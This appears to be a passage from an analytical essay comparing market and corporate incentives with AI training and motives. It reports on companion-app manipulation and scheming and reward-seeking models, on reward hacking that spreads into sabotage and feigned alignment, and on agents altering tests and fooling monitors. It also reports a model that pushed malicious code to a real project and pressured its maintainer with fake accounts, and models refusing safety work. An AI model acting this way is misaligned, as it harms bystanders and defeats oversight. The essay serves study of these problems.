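Customers can defend themselves easily if they know they need to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and tried adding short requests to the customer's message. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in OpenAI's. Wary customers may therefore avoid sponsored recommendations while others still get them, just as hotel guests who take a taxi avoid the parking charge that others pay.

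In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026), 2,012 people each chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Many more people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted those books than when a search page listed them first. Yet when people could swap their book for $1, those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep it.

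That is mildly reassuring, but the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good as the others on average and steering people towards them did little harm. Real sponsors are the companies that can afford to pay most for a sale, and a bank with hidden fees can pay more than an honest one.

### Companion apps and Character.AI

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors examined 1,200 users' farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the apps replied manipulatively to about four in ten. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at a secret or, in role-play, had the character grab the user's arm.

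They then tested such replies on American adults in controlled conversations. The most effective ones increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves, so a company that only counted messages would have mistaken annoyance for success. The clingiest replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. Replies that aroused curiosity provoked less resentment, so here too mild manipulation would probably be most profitable.

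Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, was the best-known company in this business. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. The next year a mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, and other families later sued too. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of its 2023 valuation.

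Character.AI's bankruptcy probably had causes besides the lawsuits and the user attachment at issue in them. Google had hired its founders in 2024, general chatbots could increasingly play characters too, and excluding teenagers must have reduced its user base. Any punishment by the courts and the market came years after the harm began. The bankruptcy also put users' intimate chats up for sale. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Character.AI says that adults' data will pass to the buyer but minors' will not.

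### Written rules and business buyers

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from pursuing revenue for the company as an end in itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a caring friend is. It also says Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when giving advice, although Claude should consider whether its own conduct might harm the company.

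Such documents let outsiders compare a model's conduct with its developer's promises, and they make it embarrassing for the developer to train a model to do the opposite. However, they restrict the model's aims more than the company's actions, so a model that doesn't aim at revenue can still have habits that its developer chose to increase revenue.

Developers that depend on business customers have good reason to make their models reliable, because some of those customers can check quality for themselves. An insurer, for example, can test an AI on 500 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. If the AI mishandles one claim in 100, the insurer has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one mistake. At the same error rate, a person who asks ten questions has about a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer, and may not recognise it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which earns much of its revenue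 from businesses, said that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

But a business tests for what it wants. The flight-booking service would want to know whether its assistant sold sponsored flights, and might well choose the model that sold the most of them.

### Can a company's structure resist its investors?

Hart and Zingales, who are critics of Friedman, use the term "amoral drift" to describe how a principled company can lose its principles. A bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to make the company more profitable by less scrupulous means. Each small shareholder sells, knowing that one person's choice won't decide whether the takeover succeeds. Directors who want to keep control may therefore drop the company's scruples before a bidder can.

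OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by protecting their boards from shareholders. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, while Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect most of its directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that the boards instead needed protection from staff and from the technology companies that supplied their computing. Both groups had large financial stakes, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could operate without them, so they had more power than ordinary shareholders.

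In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The staff had a lot to lose, because the dismissal threatened a share sale that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Whether this motivated them is speculation, and many may have trusted Altman more than the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out. Human staff can restrain a company by refusing to cooperate, and here they used that power to overrule the people responsible for its mission.

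The article also doubts that anyone will hold Anthropic's trustees to account. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and its larger stockholders can sue the trustees. Stockholders might sue trustees who lost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue over a strategy that was dangerous but profitable. One remedy would be to pay staff in shares that lose value if the company fails on safety. That requires a reliable measure of safety, and some harms may appear only after the staff have sold their shares, just as most of DuPont's directors had left before C8 became a scandal.

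In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27%.

### When competing biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that a user can be well served even if every AI provider has the wrong incentives. Their main condition is that the user's interests lie close to some weighted mix of the providers' interests:

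**u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c**

*u* is how good an outcome is for the user, *U₁* is how good it is for the first provider, and so on. No weight *w* can be negative, and *c* is a constant. The same weights have to work for every choice and situation.

In one example, a doctor consults several AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Suppose each AI values the patient's health but adds 4 points to its score for its sponsor's drug.

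| Drug | Benefit to patient | Value to A's AI | Value to B's AI | Value to C's AI | Average of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6.3 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 9.3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 7.3 |

Each AI prefers its own sponsor's drug. But every drug has exactly one AI biased towards it, so averaging the AIs' scores adds the same 1.3 points to each drug's benefit to the patient, and the average still ranks the drugs correctly.

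Competition among the AIs can then get the doctor the evidence she needs. If she is about to prescribe drug A, switching to B would raise the average, so at least one AI must gain from the switch and has a reason to give her the evidence for B. Collina and colleagues show that she ends up choosing as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, provided such an AI could have taught her the best choice. A similar guarantee holds if she tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one.

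The condition fails when the providers share a bias. Suppose exercise would give the patient a benefit of 9, but no company sells it. All three AIs score it at 9, so drug B has the higher average, and no set of weights corrects this for every patient. The condition can also fail if the maker of a useful drug sponsors no AI, because nothing then offsets the others' bias against that drug.

AI companies may share biases in the same way. If they all earn more when a lonely user keeps talking, none has a financial reason to make its AI suggest calling a friend. If they all train on similar ratings, their models may all flatter users. Collina and colleagues tested their condition by rewording one prompt to create 100 slightly different AI judges, and found that a mix of them matched the original's ethical judgements better than any single one. Rewording produces scattered errors, which tend to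 cancel, but a shared commercial incentive pushes every model in the same direction.

The guarantee for someone who picks a single AI also requires that she can measure how well each one serves her. An insurer can do this by testing each AI on 500 old claims, but a man asking whether to forgive his brother has no similar way to compare their answers.

It could help if AI companies charged in different ways. A company that charges a flat subscription loses money on every needless reply, so it is biased toward fewer replies, while an advertiser-funded rival is biased toward more. Adding the subscription company to the market could bring the user's interests back within the range of the companies' incentives.

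## Does a trained AI help people as an end or as a means?

Someone who can compare several AIs with different biases may get good advice whatever their motives, just as Adam Smith's customers got their dinner from self-interested tradesmen. An AI's motives matter more when she has no alternative, can't judge its answers, or has left it to do work that nobody will check. She then depends on what the AI does when helping her no longer earns the best score.

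### Three motives behind one score

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep accounts for small bakeries. A checking program scores the assistant's work, and the assistant becomes very good at the job. It might care about the bakers and have the accuracy of their accounts as a terminal goal. It might be a reward-seeker, which keeps good accounts because it expects them to score well. Or it might be a schemer, which wants influence for some purpose unrelated to bakeries and keeps good accounts so that the developer will release it and people will trust it.

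| Situation | Cares about the bakers | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker scores accounts correctly | Keeps good accounts | Keeps good accounts | Keeps good accounts |
| The checker mistakenly rewards hiding a loss | Reports the loss | Hides it | Hides it, unless this might get it retrained |
| The developer offers a high score for a harmful act, to see what happens | Declines | Accepts | Declines, to stay trusted |
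| It could take lasting control at little risk | Declines | Depends on whether control would raise its score | Takes control |

As long as the checker works, we can't use good accounts to tell apart a reward-seeker, a schemer and a model that cares about people. Offering a high score for a harmful act would expose the reward-seeker if it believed the offer, but the schemer and the model that cares would both pass this test.

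### What training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a way to predict which motive a model will end up with. The paper treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence what it does. A pattern can be as narrow as a tendency to close every bracket in a program or as broad as a desire for high scores. Training strengthens patterns that lead to high-scoring actions. A pattern's eventual influence therefore depends on how well those actions score and on how likely the pattern was to arise in the first place.

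Training can strengthen a motive that isn't about the score, as long as acting on it tends to raise the score. For example, a model might want a large number to appear in the file where its developer records results. If it can't alter the file, it has to do the task well to get that number, so training strengthens the motive. But it will alter the file instead if it can do so without affecting the score used in training, and then training doesn't strengthen the motive. Similarly, a manager who wants only impressive accounts may run a good bakery or falsify the books, depending on how closely the auditors look.

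Reward-seekers, schemers and kludges can all earn the highest possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris use "kludge" to mean a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when writing code and agreeing with the user when chatting. A kludge works well if the developer uses only a few kinds of score, but in an unfamiliar task it does worse than a model that can work out what will score well and wants to do it.

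The motive that the developer intended usually earns slightly less than the maximum score, because scoring has flaws. Suppose the checker wrongly gives no credit for honest accounts in 2% of cases. Inside the model, a pattern of caring about the bakers starts with 90% of the influence, and a pattern of reward-seeking has the other 10%. If each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its average score, as growth factors changed the market shares of the four banks, caring has 86% of the influence after 20 rounds, 54% after 100 and 14% after 200. If the developer reduces the checker's error rate to one case in 1,000, caring still has 89% after 100 rounds. Real training is much less tidy, but its outcome also depends on what the model was like at the start, how flawed the score is and how long training continues.

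Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that training will push models to the highest possible score. Many ways of cheating would raise the score, but a model never tries them in training and so never learns them. A great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, which makes scheming more likely. But wanting a high score directly takes less reasoning than wanting it as a means to something else, which makes scheming less likely. Nobody has measured how strong these considerations are, so the behavioural selection model is more useful for organising the disagreement about motives than for resolving it.

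Means can also turn into ends. A schemer that only ever earns reward in training may lose the further goal that the reward was meant to serve, since it never acts on that goal, and come to want reward for its own sake. Similarly, a baker who took up the trade for the money may come to take pride in her bread.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out two major influences on motives, culture and reflection. Both shape much of what people want, and they may also shape what AIs want once AIs can remember, learn on the job and share ideas with one another. Reflection might even be the main cause of an advanced AI's motives.

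Some researchers reject the question of what an AI wants. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris partly agree. They treat a motive as a way to summarise and predict what a model does, which need not correspond to any particular mechanism inside it. Users lose little by accepting this view, because "it cares about the bakers" is still either true or false. On this view, it means roughly that the assistant would report the loss even when the checker rewards hiding it.

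### How closely does a trained model resemble a firm?

| | Firm | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What selection acts on | The whole organisation, which grows or shrinks | The numbers inside the model, and the choice of which version to release |
| Who keeps the gains | Its owners, and the firm itself when it reinvests | The developer |
| Where the goal is written down | Company law and the accounts | The developer's published rules and its scoring method |
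| How often feedback comes | Monthly or yearly, mixed with luck | Up to millions of scored answers in training |
| What it starts with | People who already have values | Text that people wrote |
| Who can inspect and correct it | Auditors and courts, partially and slowly | The developer, which can rerun and retrain it |

The comparison with firms holds best when a developer chooses between finished versions of an AI by their popularity or revenue. It also holds for the reward used in training because, like profit, it leaves out whatever nobody has measured.

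The comparison between corporations and AI is weaker on who keeps the gains. A profitable firm can use its money to hire lawyers and buy shops or rivals, whereas a model that earns its developer $1 million keeps none of it. The model gains only in the sense that the developer runs more copies of it, much as a bakery uses a successful bread recipe more often. An AI agent that controlled its own money would be much closer to a firm.

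The written goals differ too. Delaware law requires directors to treat the stockholders' benefit as the end, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules instruct their models not to put the company's revenue first. As written, these rules give a chatbot more freedom to care about customers than a director has. But a developer's rules affect a model only if the developer trains on them, and where they conflict with the score used in training, training reinforces the behavior that scores higher.

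Human text gives a model a very different start from the one natural selection gave animals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that models have to learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. This is plausible, but con artists also understand honesty very well, and human text includes many of them. A firm has a similar advantage because its people had consciences before they joined.

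The biggest difference is that a developer can inspect a model more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a corporation. Nobody can return DuPont's executives to their 1984 meeting, change one line of the memo and see whether they still decide to keep using C8. A developer can rerun a model's decision hundreds of times with changes like this. If the results are bad, the developer can retrain the model to remove a bad motive that earlier training favoured. But retraining until the model passes every test may produce one that behaves well only when tested, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only during tests. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a competent schemer is less likely than a reward-seeker to fail inspection, because being released serves its goals.

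### The AI counterparts of corporate failures

Putting chalk in bread has the closest counterpart in AI. A model deceives the user rating it when it reports that it has booked a ticket and the user can't see that the booking failed. Sycophancy that the user can't detect works the same way, as did the false sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*.

People who are affected by an AI agent's work but have no part in scoring it are like the neighbours who breathe a bakery's smoke. If a user asks an agent to get a program running by the evening, she will rate it on whether the program runs, and her rating won't account for any computing power the agent took from another department unless she finds out.

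Lobbying corresponds to influencing the grader. A coding agent might alter the tests used to grade its work, which is like a firm rewriting the law instead of obeying it. An agent can also sway a language-model grader, deliberately or not, by giving it a convincing account of events. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, and found that a new monitor would have missed the worst one. The monitor reads a model's written reasoning, and in that case the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated and nobody was at risk. Accounting regulators were in a similar position when they relied on banks and auditors to explain goodwill to them.

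### Cheating that spreads

Training appears to teach models more than which behaviors score well. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests report success without solving the problem. Once the model cheated regularly, it also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code and pretending to share its trainers' aims.

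The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated, but its misconduct elsewhere became much rarer. Similarly, people can bluff at poker, where everyone accepts bluffing, without becoming less honest at work.

This result bears on motive because the two versions of the model behaved differently afterwards, even though both had cheated and earned high scores for it. What a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on how it interprets the rewarded act, and it presumably learns that interpretation from human text. Market selection does not depend on interpretation in this way. A bakery that profits from adding chalk to its bread grows by the same amount whether its staff consider this fraud or think of chalk as a traditional ingredient.

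*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both the spread and the remedy in a simple, publicly available set of tasks, averaging four or five training runs for each condition. Making the tasks harder to cheat on also reduced the misconduct. The researchers then tried to change what the model believed about cheating by first training it on invented documents. It appeared to accept the new belief when they tested it, but learning to cheat still made it misbehave elsewhere. The technique did work when they used it to teach a new association instead of overriding an old one. A model's stated beliefs are therefore an unreliable guide to how further training will change it.

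Reframing also has limits. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it, rather than remove it. A model might then behave well in ordinary conversation but badly when something in the context resembles the tasks on which it learned to cheat.

### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted people who had no part in its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given it an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted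 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

In its reasoning, the model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the exercise's designers had made the person up. This could have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by returning the model to the moment before the attack. They edited its summary of its own work to include up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person, then let it continue while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they asked it what it thought of the plan.

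When given about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 facts in the summary. Adding a section headed "do not attack" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm someone. The size of this gap between what models said and did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch.

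Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among programmers, and sometimes the year, 2026, which was the correct date. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was finishing the task.

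Anthropic found the same bias in the separate incident that had fooled its monitor. When it showed individual pieces of evidence from that incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when its answer didn't affect a task.

A strong habit of finishing tasks, alongside a weaker concern for bystanders, explains this behaviour better than any of the three pure motives. A model that cared about people above all would have stopped once it judged that somebody would be hurt. A schemer would have little reason to risk exposure over a puzzle, and Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to avoid oversight. There is also little sign that Mythos 5 was thinking about its score.

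The origin of the habit is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. Anthropic found such reasoning in its own training records, but the reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

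Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises with similar temptations. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main factor in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
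| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same motives might have gone ahead, just as a baker who leaves chalk out of her bread only because she can't find any might add it if she could.

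OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also acted outside its instructions in AISI's tests. The company told Scientific American that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic likewise thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyberattack. Both companies make a reasonable point about how often this happens, but as Yudkowsky and Soares argued, unusual cases are the ones that help to tell motives apart.

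### When a model suspects a test

Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5 in these exercises, but they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, although it identified the exercise's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from being better at spotting tests.

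Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and the model did not suspect they were tests, a true rate of such attempts above 1% is unlikely. But if it recognised 270 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 would be evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. No attempts in 30 runs would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

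Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, as it may have in the vending-machine simulations. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after saying that the environment was simulated.

Yet models sometimes also believe that real work is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report, citing OpenAI, that a coding agent used by the company's own staff expressed this belief in 0.76% of cases, which would amount to 7,600 in every million.

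### Evidence of sincere helpfulness

Models have also behaved well in ways that a purely score-driven or scheming model would have had little reason to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues put four leading models in the role of coding assistant at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no case of sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused the work openly. Refusing is unhelpful, but it risks a low score and draws attention, so it fits a model with scruples better than one that wants only reward or trust.

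In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the system was real. It carried on in most reruns, so its stopping was partly luck. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after wrongly assuming it was allowed to, but it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its conduct therefore depended on permission as well as on finishing the task.

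Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for signs that they had reached the internet, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as severe as the four it had reported. Most of those records gave the models no opportunity for such an attack, and Claude might have missed behavior that it would excuse. Still, if the models were widely inclined to break out of exercises, the search would probably have found more signs of it.

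None of this proves that models care about people for their own sake. A model might equally have learned separate rules against sabotage and unauthorised access. But the behavioural selection model gives no reason to dismiss sincere care. Developers make helpfulness very prominent in training, and they don't train long enough to eliminate every motive that scores slightly below the maximum.

Sincere care would not guarantee honesty. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, has schemed in experiments to protect values such as animal welfare but rarely schemed otherwise. It seems to have valued animal welfare as an end and treated its trainers as an obstacle to it. A model that cared deeply about a baker might likewise hide a loss from her to spare her feelings.

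### Dogs and employees

The economist Tyler Cowen has pointed to dogs as a more hopeful precedent than firms for a useful agent with motives of its own. Breeders judged dogs largely by their behaviour, yet most owners believe, probably rightly, that their dogs are fond of them. Real attachment may be the easiest way to produce reliably friendly behaviour. The comparison is weaker if an AI can work out that it is being tested, since a dog can't.

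In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AIs that gain power and look after themselves, even if most developers mean well. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection made animals selfish because nobody was choosing which ones bred. They think AI development is more like domestication, which tends to make animals tamer, because people choose which AIs to copy. The comparison with domestication fits a developer that inspects its models and rejects the dangerous ones. It would fit less well if companies had to adopt whatever AI earned most, or if AI systems chose which AIs to copy.

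Employees may be the closest precedent for the mixture of motives in the evidence so far. A nurse who would leave if the hospital stopped paying her may still care a great deal about her patients. She comes to work because she is paid, but much of what she does when no manager is watching comes from concern for her patients. Most employers rely on both motives, and a patient needs to know which one is "real" only if they conflict.

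Wages also suggest a way to manage an AI's unintended motives. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such motives to hunger, which natural selection produced but a modern society can satisfy cheaply. If a model wants high scores, its developer could promise it high scores, so that it has no reason to cheat or escape control to get them, just as a well-fed employee has no need to steal bread. This requires that the model believe the promise and that its want have a limit. It would do little about a schemer that wanted as much influence as possible.
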